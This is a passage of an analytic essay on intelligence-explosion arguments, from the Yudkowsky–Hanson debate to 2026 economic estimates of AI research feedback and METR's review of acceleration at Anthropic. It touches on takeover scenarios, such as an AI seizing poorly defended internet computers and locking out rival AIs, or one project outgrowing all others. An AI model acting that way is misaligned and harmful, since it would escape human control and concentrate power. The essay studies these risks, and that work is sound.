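Yudkowsky found EURISKO more interesting. Douglas Lenat built it before Cyc, the hand-entered database of facts, and Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had made. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases". Some of its heuristics proposed new ones, and EURISKO could apply those heuristics to any of its rules, including the heuristics themselves. It designed computer circuits and fleets for a war game called Traveller, and it became Traveller champion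 without having played a human before. Lenat helped by pruning its rules. Eventually its improvements stopped leading to further improvements, and Lenat could not restart the process.

Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked insight. It changed its rules blindly or by simple procedures, so it could not search well enough to keep finding good changes. Lenat, who created EURISKO, thought it knew too little. He concluded that AIs learn slowly because they start with almost no knowledge, and that someone would have to enter a great deal by hand before a machine could learn by itself. Hanson found this plausible, and argued that anyone who admired EURISKO as much as Yudkowsky did should take its creator's conclusion seriously. Yudkowsky answered that the entries in Lenat's Cyc database were not real knowledge, just as a chimpanzee trained to hold up the right signs does not know that Paris is the capital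 of France.

EURISKO shows, as both men accepted, that a program's ability to rewrite its own rules is not enough for an explosion. It doesn't settle whose explanation was right, since both explanations came after the event and concern a single program. Yudkowsky also said that a team led by the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had tools for making better tools, but that these were too weak to keep k above 1. Such failures don't decide between the two views, because Yudkowsky would expect them below the threshold and Hanson would expect them if there were no threshold.

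### A few deep insights or many small ones

Recursive self-improvement is much more powerful if a few discoveries about thinking in general remain to be made, each of which would improve a mind at everything. Hanson considered this the key issue in the dispute. He thought such discoveries were rare, but he agreed in 2011 that if there were many, an AI that found one and rebuilt itself around it might find the next before anyone else, and so on until it could learn more in a few weeks than the rest of the world knew.

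He relied on research into economic and technical innovation, which he said had found that most of the value comes from many small innovations. Innovations of wide scope are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them. He added that older AI researchers tended to see each new architecture as a rearrangement of earlier ones, and that recent successes had come mostly from cheaper hardware and combining many modest contributions. His example was IBM's Watson, which had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

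Hanson illustrated this in February 2010 by comparing minds to cities. The land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, largely because of how the city brings people together, yet nobody understands in depth how the city works. Someone who discovered a general theory of cities could design a far better one, sell the land for trillions, pay for research into an even better theory and repeat the process. Nobody worries about this, because a good city depends on getting a vast number of details right. Hanson thought the same was true of minds, whose parts depend on one another so intricately that only gradual improvement works.

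Yudkowsky replied during their debate at Jane Street that the mind appears to have a small number of major systems that do particular jobs, much as the body has one heart instead of a hundred little ones. He also noted that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests that something general affects performance. Hanson thought the test scores had more ordinary explanations, such as clever people marrying each other or a difference in brain chemistry, and saw little reason to think that clever people's brains had a different architecture.

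They also disagreed about what to conclude from human mistakes. Psychologists have found many systematic errors in human reasoning, and most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that evolution had left a lot of room for improvement. Hanson replied that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and the resources it uses, and that it wasn't clear these errors did people much harm in the choices they usually face. As computing gets cheaper, machines will be able to reason more accurately, but every competing team will benefit from that without needing any special insight.

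I find Hanson's reply strong, though limited in scope. A long list of flaws shows that better minds are possible, but not how much work it takes to find each improvement, and a sudden jump depends on how much work that is. Yudkowsky has a good answer to a different claim, that progress should run out near the human level. No evidence suggests that human brains are close to the best possible, so if an AI's returns stayed high up to that level, there would be no obvious reason for its progress to stop there.

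### The mediocre self-improver

Christiano accepted that AIs would help to improve AIs, and he expected the results to be very large. In "Takeoff Speeds", he disputed that this would happen without a build-up. He argued that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it, and that people will already be using the mediocre one to speed up their research. The world will therefore have changed by the time the great one appears.

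Yudkowsky's example of the nuclear pile is a reply of sorts to the argument that a mediocre version would come first. A pile with k = 0.9994 is a mediocre version of one with k = 1.0006, and it did come first, but its behaviour was different in kind. A smooth change in an AI's design could likewise carry it across a threshold. In "Hard Takeoff" he suggested this might happen when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook.

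But the same arithmetic also supports Christiano. Suppose people supply one improvement, and each improvement leads to k more. If k is below 1, the total is 1 + k + k² + ... = 1/(1 − k). The AI therefore multiplies the value of the researchers' work by 2 at k = 0.5, by 10 at k = 0.9 and by 100 at k = 0.99. This is why the radiation in Chicago rose to a higher level each time Fermi's team pulled the rod out. People working with an AI just below the threshold should notice something remarkable, provided the AI stays there long enough for the extra improvements to arrive.

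Whether the change is sudden and comes without warning therefore depends on how long it stays there. If k rises slowly over several years through small advances by researchers, Christiano's build-up will be hard to miss. If an AI gains ten thousand times the computing power in an afternoon, k might jump from 0.5 to well above 1 and skip most of the build-up. Yudkowsky did not rule out a smooth path. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", his post of 3 December 2008, he described an AI that could not usefully modify itself and that researchers improved fairly steadily until it reached average human ability. He thought this less likely than an AI that took over its own improvement while still less intelligent than its makers.

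Fermi could calculate his threshold in advance, but nobody can do this for an AI. Yudkowsky's 2013 estimate ranged from something slightly better than an optimizing compiler to a machine equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, his example of extreme human intelligence, running fast and working on many problems at once. He reasoned that if even that machine could not design a better AI, people could not either. His median guess was somewhere in the middle, and he said he based it mostly on ignorance.

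## Whether AI research feeds back strongly enough

Since Yudkowsky made that guess, economists have put a related question in a form that data can help answer. If AIs do the research that improves AI software, does each improvement speed up the next by more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down? The answer depends on r, a ratio of two quantities that people can try to measure.

### The growth law

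Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of the software. A doubles when a developer can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. R is research effort, and dA/dt is the rate at which the software improves.

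The exponent λ is below 1 when researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's results. At λ = 0.6, doubling research effort raises the rate of progress by only about 52%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the software's percentage growth rate by about 29%, unless research effort rises to make up for it. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, β has been well above zero, so steady progress has required more and more research.

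Now suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β), which is again of the form dy/dt = y^a, with a = 1 + λ − β. Progress therefore accelerates when λ is larger than β, or equivalently, when r = λ/β is above 1.

| With β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, r = 0.8 | λ = 0.6, r = 1.2 |
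|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | about 7% longer | about 7% shorter |
| Time for ten doublings | 13.9 times the first | 7.5 times the first |
| Time for twenty doublings | 41.8 times the first | 11.2 times the first |
| Time for all doublings | no limit | about 15 times the first |

As Cunningham and colleagues point out, Good's explosion needn't follow even if machines go on designing better machines.

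An r above 1 doesn't make progress sudden by itself, either. One common estimate is that AI software triples in efficiency each year, doubling about every seven and a half months. If AIs took over the research at that pace and r were 1.2, the whole series of doublings would take more than nine years. For a takeoff within a year, progress would also have to jump when the AIs took over, because there were suddenly far more researchers or much faster ones. A tenfold jump would shorten the nine years to about eleven months. But with r = 0.8, the same jump would still produce ten doublings in under eleven months, which would have taken more than six years at the old pace. So a large burst of progress is possible even with r below 1, though it would then fade.

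In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the nonprofit research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden therefore estimate the initial speed-up separately from r, and also how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They put the chance at about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and at about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into the same time. These are years at the recent pace, to which both chips and software contributed, but in the explosion all the progress would come from software.

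Those percentages assume that AIs have already automated AI research, so they aren't estimates that an explosion will happen. Three years of progress in one would be startling, but far slower than Hanson's sixty doublings of power in a week. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that Davidson also considered a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year possible, while research based on interviews with AI researchers put the speed-up at between 2 and 20 times.

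### Estimates of r

When software grows at a steady percentage rate, rising research effort must exactly offset rising difficulty. So r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort, and we can calculate it without knowing λ and β separately.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that software improves threefold each year, based on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. They assume that research effort also triples each year, because staff at the leading laboratories and computing power for experiments have both grown at roughly that rate. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of 1, exactly on the boundary.

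That result depends heavily on which estimate of software progress is used. Others that they list range from 2.5 times a year, for the first main stage of training at the largest scale, to 10 times a year for the whole process. If effort still triples each year, r is about 0.8 with the lowest estimate and 2.1 with the highest. The growth of effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has grown faster than the estimate allows, r is lower.

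Other work doesn't narrow the range much. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) say an earlier study by Erdil and colleagues found that an r above 1 was possible, but that the evidence was imperfect and varied by field. Davidson and Houlden say that their paper and an earlier one by Eth and Davidson both rely heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so agreement between the two papers adds little. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, but it only shows that β is above zero, and progress would still accelerate if λ were larger than β.

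### Whether computing power holds research back

The calculation so far assumes that research consists only of thinking, which AIs can supply in growing amounts. But AI research also requires experiments, which need chips. If a laboratory had a million AIs doing research and the same number of chips as before, most of the AIs might spend their time waiting for results.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how easily one input can replace another. Suppose thinking and computing power have equal weight in research, and a laboratory gets a hundred times as many researchers but no more computing power. At σ = 2, its effective research effort rises about thirtyfold. At σ = 0.5, its effort slightly less than doubles, and even an unlimited number of researchers couldn't more than double it.

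Whitfill and Wu worked out how this affects an explosion driven by software alone. If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires r to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, it requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, because the shortage of chips eventually cancels the benefit of extra researchers. They considered it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

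In the case between the two, σ = 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by the weight of thinking in research. One estimate put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training leading models. If the weight of thinking is also a third, r would have to exceed 3, which is higher than any of the figures above.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If computing power and researchers can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by using far more computing power per researcher. They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

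The result changed completely when they counted experiments instead of raw computing power. In this version, researchers need to test ideas on models close in size to the best current ones. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as chips got cheaper. The estimate of σ was now −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the laboratory can also run more experiments.

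The data don't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was a third of the computing power used for training, in every company and every year. They took the ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is almost the reverse, with about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio matters little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong, and the second badly so. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

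Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argued that a shortage of chips need not stop AI progress from accelerating. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so an AI that keeps improving algorithms could run experiments ever faster on the same chips.

This feedback works if researchers can learn what they need from small models, because each improvement then reduces the compute needed for the next round of tests. It breaks down if they have to test near the scale of the best model because, as Whitfill and Wu point out, a better algorithm makes the experiments and the main training run more efficient by the same proportion. Developers would use the compute they saved to train a better model, and the experiments would have to grow to match it.

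Some evidence suggests that progress in algorithms depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues, as reported by Cunningham and colleagues, found that algorithms for the first main stage of training had improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. If many discoveries help only in larger training runs, part of past software progress depended on buying more chips. An AI confined to the chips it started with would then gain less from its ideas than the historical record suggests.

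### How strong the feedback is now

The growth law with R equal to A describes research that AIs do alone. In 2026 people and AIs share the work, which makes the feedback weaker. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, distinguishes two ways that better software can help. It can give a company more AI work from each chip, and it can reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. If research needs every task done, more copies of an AI are soon held up by the tasks it can't do, so the second kind of improvement becomes essential. The paper leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it can't settle the dispute over chips.

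Cunningham and colleagues proposed a test that works for partial automation. They multiply r by the effect of a more capable AI on research effort and by the effect of better software on capability. If the product is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without more staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

Capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many AI tests into one number. If r is 1, past data on how the index responds to computing power imply that the product exceeds 1 when each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. To reach that threshold, switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research as a whole at least 15% more productive.

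Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues thought this estimate was very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points would be only about 9% per point. They concluded that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining, though it appeared to be getting stronger.

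This average could be too low for the most recent points. If most of the fourfold gain came from the last few points, the return on each new point might already be near 15%. But the calculation also inflates the result by treating people's estimates of their own productivity as if they measured total research effort, which includes chips and other inputs that AI doesn't multiply.

The same month, the futurist Ramez Naam was more sceptical, estimating in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. According to Noahpinion's summary, he argued that AI could still automate only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in ability would add less speed than the last, and that further progress would require exponentially more money and computing power. He also saw no sign yet that AI was improving faster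 than before. He acknowledged that he could be wrong, since forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer who often writes about AI, expects the change to come much more abruptly. Noahpinion reports that he compares AI research with mathematics, where models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026. He thinks both fields reward working persistently through many fairly easy improvements. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that AI's share of research will grow smoothly. It is limited, though, because many ideas in AI research can be tested only by training a new model, while a mathematician can check a proof without doing so.

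Anthropic's own figures look more dramatic than either calculation. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* cites the company's claim that its models wrote 80% of its new code in May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's reports that the amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and that a model called Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons. All of these figures are self-reported, and more code doesn't mean equally more progress, since engineers may use AI to write code for tasks they would once have skipped.

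### An outside look at Anthropic

The best independent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Tom Cunningham, who led the September paper, works there. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

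The team found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main measurement, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

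Unreleased models made a large difference to the result. Anthropic's published estimate, based on fewer models, was about 1.7. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. This helps explain why Naam saw no acceleration in September, and it means outsiders may learn of an acceleration late.

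METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but that METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted so long. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

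Most of the help came from AIs assisting people, though the team saw signs that AIs working alone would soon contribute more. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. The gap between twelve and two also shows that individual productivity is a poor guide to the pace of a whole company.

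There are good reasons to treat the factor of two with caution. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if the data include other companies' models. The tests are mostly tasks with clear answers, and Infobae adds that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details could show rivals how to go faster, but agreed that removing them made METR's work harder to check. He also said AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say by how much.

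Feedback can double the pace of progress and still be too weak to sustain itself. If s, the product of Cunningham's three quantities, stays below 1 and staff and chips keep growing as before, feedback eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − s), as in a nuclear pile below its threshold. A doubling implies an s of 0.5, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies roughly 0.2 to 0.7. Naam's estimate implies an s between 0.1 and 0.2, which would speed progress up by only 11% to 25%. If METR is right about both the size of the acceleration and its cause, Naam's figure is too low.

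That calculation assumes the pace has settled. If s had just passed 1, the pace would also have doubled at some point as it rose, so researchers can't distinguish the two cases from a single measurement. They could do so by watching whether progress keeps accelerating when growth in computing power and staff does not. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

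Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold similar to this test. One way to reach it is for AI to help produce two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year, if the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In its August risk report, the company estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the risk report, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

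On 10 November Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had now met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But Anthropic doesn't identify the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects, so readers can't check the forecast.

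Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic had already crossed the line by the time METR published its assessment. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and had not seen the full version. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That forecast depends on the compounding, which would require s to reach 1 and stay there, and the published evidence doesn't show that it has.

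### What an r above 1 would leave open

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could stop early. Suppose training a model requires two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting the computing power for that step by a factor of a thousand would roughly halve the total, and further improvements to it would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such a short-lived acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to be better at some parts of research than others, especially those where a program can check the answer quickly.

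For the same reason, an AI could get much better at improving software without getting much better at anything else. Such an AI might write superb training code but remain poor at persuading people or running a factory, whereas Yudkowsky's scenario requires it to act on the world as well. Cunningham and colleagues considered a fast rise in narrow abilities like this more likely in the near term than a fast rise in the broad abilities that affect the economy.

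The growth law also doesn't specify who owns the software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, think an explosion in software alone would probably concentrate power in one company or country. They expect one that also involves designing and manufacturing chips to spread power across many countries and industries. An r above 1 would make a sudden rise more believable, but a field with many competitors could have the same r as a field with one leader far ahead of the rest.

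## Whether one project could leave all others behind

Strong feedback would speed up every AI project that had it. The 2008 claim also requires one project to keep the gains to itself long enough to outgrow everyone else. Yudkowsky noticed that most of his critics rejected "fast", while Hanson rejected "local". Much of the gap between the two estimates comes from Hanson's objection to "local", because he already expected very fast growth in the economy as a whole.

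Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the other five conditions in Hanson's sentence are all met. To keep the probability of the whole claim below 1%, that person must put the chance of a single winner, given those five conditions, at about 3% or less. If Yudkowsky's 70% covers the whole claim, he must put that same chance at 70% or more.

Speed and locality are hard to separate, though. On 30 November 2008, the day before Yudkowsky sorted his critics this way, Hanson wrote in "Stuck In Throat" that he found the speed hardest to believe. He gave the example of an AI that doubles its abilities in an hour. He objected largely because an hour is so much shorter than one team's usual lead over another, or the time a team takes to react, that one project could leave the rest behind.

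### UberTool and Engelbart

People use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes a set of tools improves unusually quickly because the tools help improve one another. Hanson explains in Hanson and Yudkowsky that these bursts usually end soon. He counted at most three in history that were big and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. In his parable, a company called UberTool plans to take over the world by improving its own tools. An investor in UberTool would have to believe that the company had found another such burst and could keep the benefits to itself.

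Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of brains, farming or industry, and preferably well above farming, to allow for exaggeration. He added that he would distrust the company if it talked about discounted future cash flows, because people who really believed in such a plan would not talk that way.

The next day Hanson named Douglas Engelbart as the person he thought had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another. His team built a working system of linked documents, and in 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, including in detail what people would do with it, and he ran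 a skilled team on that plan for years. Hanson asked what chance of taking over the world it would have been reasonable to give this team.

Engelbart never suggested that his project might leave all others behind, and it came nowhere near doing so. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Their tools do not seem to have made them radically productive, even at improving their tools. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have seen a demonstration of modern software. A useful tool depends on thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Engelbart's ideas spread to everybody rather than staying with his own team.

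Yudkowsky replied by asking how Engelbart differed from the two earlier cases in which something did take over the world. He said he did not mean farming or industry, so he presumably meant the origin of life and the rise of human brains. His answer was that Engelbart's output did not feed back into its source quickly or deeply enough. A better mouse made its designers a little more productive but did not change their brains, whereas an AI could produce a better AI. Hanson was not sure he understood this, and he did not see why early wins should help an AI win again any more than they help a team of people with good tools.

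Engelbart is one case, and both men could explain it. His failure is good evidence that a head start on a general technology is not enough to leave other projects behind, but it is weaker evidence about a project whose product does the inventing.

### What makes a gap wide or narrow

On 16 November Hanson generalised the point by listing fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor in a field gets ahead of the others, using makers of lawnmowers and mobile phones as examples. Six of these factors matter most for AI.

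Three factors widen the gap between the leading project and the rest. The first is what Hanson called "lumpy design". If a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices, a team that gets them right will be far ahead, whereas the effects of many small choices tend to average out. The second is cumulative advantage, where winning one round supplies the resources to win the next. The third is a very valuable resource that is easy to seize and defend, because whoever reaches it first pulls further ahead. In the comments, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that takes over all the poorly defended computers on the internet and may then keep other AIs out of them.

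The other three narrow the gap. When firms buy inputs from each other, some of a winner's gains go to its suppliers. When information leaks, competitors copy whoever is best. Shared standards make leaks more useful, because a rival that builds things in a similar way can use what it learns.

When more projects compete, the leader is usually closer to the runner-up but further above the average, so it can be barely ahead of its nearest rival and still far ahead of almost all the others.

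Hanson applied this list to history. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, the most unequal outcome possible. The first farmers and the first industrial nations gained a much smaller advantage over their neighbours. He thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily, partly because people shared more standards, and he saw this as a good sign.

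Yudkowsky agreed with every factor, so the dispute was over how they would apply to AI. He added several more, arguing that competitors would differ more in performance if their designs were very different, and would share more information if they had the same values and did not see themselves as racing for a single prize. Engelbart had been happy to share the mouse with fellow scientists, but Yudkowsky thought AI projects with different values would be less likely to cooperate.

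### Whether AIs could trade what they learn

He made his main case for "local" on 3 December, in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality". There he described the future he thought Hanson expected if AI came before brain emulation, while warning that he might have misread Hanson. In that future, many AIs, each as good as people in its own specialty, would trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy of AIs and their owners would grow explosively together.

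Yudkowsky doubted that AIs would specialize in this way. A human ability like biology research draws on many parts of the brain, which pass information to one another. He compared an AI with only this ability to an economy that could manufacture toasters but not light bulbs. An AI that could do a biologist's whole job could probably learn many other jobs, so it would have less need of trading partners.

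He also thought that AIs would find it hard to trade knowledge. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it and builds further ideas on that concept. Their thoughts are then in effect written in different languages, even if both AIs run the same code. If their designs differ too, translation becomes an enormous job. In 2008 a programmer starting a new AI project could download raw data, such as a collection of chess games, but could not buy processed knowledge from another program and plug it in. Cheaper computing would make it even more tempting to relearn everything from the data instead of trading.

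Design improvements would be hard to share for the same reason. An AI could change its own source code far more easily than it could adapt the change for another AI "written on different source code". AIs that understood AI theory might sell each other abstract insights, but Yudkowsky thought that AIs this sophisticated would probably appear only after a takeoff had begun. Until then, only the AI that made an improvement would benefit from it and from the further improvements it led to.

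Hanson answered three days later in "Shared AI Wins". He thought the variety of AI designs in 2008 was typical of a young technology. Inventors once tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. Then people found out what worked, the popular approaches got locked in, and competitors turned to small variations on them. A loner who started from scratch rarely beat established groups that shared enough to build on each other's improvements. He thought AI researchers neglected compatibility because they cared more about writing papers than building real systems.

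Hanson also thought an AI would need a great deal of content, including both facts and whatever helps a mind direct its attention well. Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby doesn't simply have a good architecture that takes in raw data. Hanson said that genes lead a baby to look for certain sorts of patterns, and that parents then point out the useful ones. An AI would likewise have to inherit large parts of what humanity had already learned. If many projects can draw on the same inheritance, none gets far ahead by having it.

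### How the sharing turned out

Hanson did much better on this part of the argument. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review that scores the two men's predictions, calls him the clear winner on trading knowledge and entirely right on trading improvements. Developers converged first on neural networks and then largely on one design, the transformer. A better transformer helps with speech, text and images. Engineers can adapt a language model to handle pictures without great difficulty. They can also average the numbers inside two image generators that different people have adapted from the same model, and get a working mixture of both.

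The averaging works because the two networks have so much in common. It therefore does not answer Yudkowsky's example of the apple, in which each AI learns separately. Distillation comes closer. One developer trains a "student" model on the output of another developer's "teacher" model, so that the student learns to do what the teacher does. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported complaints in July 2026 that Chinese laboratories were doing this with American models. Several of the laboratories deny that their progress came from it. Distillation does not require translating the teacher's internal concepts, because the student learns from answers written in English or computer code. Yudkowsky was right that raw thoughts are hard to move between minds, but rivals can get a lot of the benefit from the finished answers.

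People have arranged nearly all of this sharing, whereas Yudkowsky was writing about AIs that would trade with each other. The difference hardly matters to the question of locality, since improvements still spread between companies when engineers carry them. It would matter in a very fast takeoff, because engineers need weeks or months to copy an improvement.

### Lead times and doubling times

Hanson's point about lead times and reaction times can be written as a formula. If capability doubles every T and a follower is a time L behind on the same path, the leader is 2^(L/T) times as capable.

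| Capability doubles every | Follower one week behind | Follower four months behind |
|---|---|---|
| four months | 1.04 times | 2 times |
| month | 1.2 times | 16 times |
| week | 2 times | about 170,000 times |
| day | 128 times | a number with 37 digits |

If capability doubled every hour, as in Hanson's example, a project with a one-day lead would be about 17 million times as capable as its nearest rival. Any real system would hit a limit well before that, but at that speed it would hardly matter how close the race was at the start. If capability doubled every four months, a project with a four-month lead would be only twice as capable as its nearest rival.

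Copying limits how far ahead the leader can get. If rivals can reproduce anything the leader does within a month, the leader can never be more than a month ahead. A one-month lead would amount to a factor of 2 with monthly doubling and about 20 with weekly doubling.

The table assumes a constant doubling time. If doublings get faster or slower, a lead changes in size even if nobody copies anyone. The equation dy/dt = y^a models this, where y is ability and a measures how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. If a = 1 and a follower starts along the same path when the leader completes its first doubling, the leader stays twice as capable. With the same head start and a = 0.8, the leader's relative lead shrinks to about 21% by the time it has doubled ten times. At a = 1.2 the lead grows, and by the time the leader has completed the sixty doublings that Hanson thought a takeover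 would require, the follower has completed about fifteen.

The strength of the feedback therefore affects whether a single AI gets far ahead, as well as how suddenly it does so. Someone who is confident that *a* is above 1 has reason to expect one winner even from a close race, unless copying is quick. The evidence on research feedback allows values on either side of 1, so it doesn't settle whether one project would leave the others behind.

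All this arithmetic treats capability as one quantity. In "Stuck In Throat", Hanson also questioned whether a single measure of "smarts" could summarise what different AIs can do. A follower might be six months behind the leader at writing software but slightly ahead at something else the leader needs.

### How far apart the developers are

By 2026 researchers could measure some of these leads. The research organisation Epoch AI tracked how long each model held the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed on top for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From then until June 2026, seventeen other models took the lead. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and all for less than a hundred days.

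Seven weeks underestimates how long a company leads, because the model that takes first place often comes from the company that already held it. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, then OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98. Epoch's scores also suggest that OpenAI's models held first place for about seven months, from April 2025 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November. But Epoch counted any increase in score as a change of leader, even one smaller than the margin of error.

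The size of the lead is more informative than its duration. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a lead in points can be converted into time. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, xAI's Grok 4 was 2.9 points behind, or about two and a half months of progress at that rate. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out 0.3 points below OpenAI's best model, about a week of progress and far too small a difference to measure reliably.

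Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give an idea of how quickly abilities reach people outside the leading companies. Epoch AI found that the best of them were on average four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026. It had earlier found a three-month lag for 2023 to October 2025. The four-month figure comes from a lenient test, in which an open model has caught up if it beats the older closed one in at least 5% of resampled scores. If the open model's estimated score must be strictly higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

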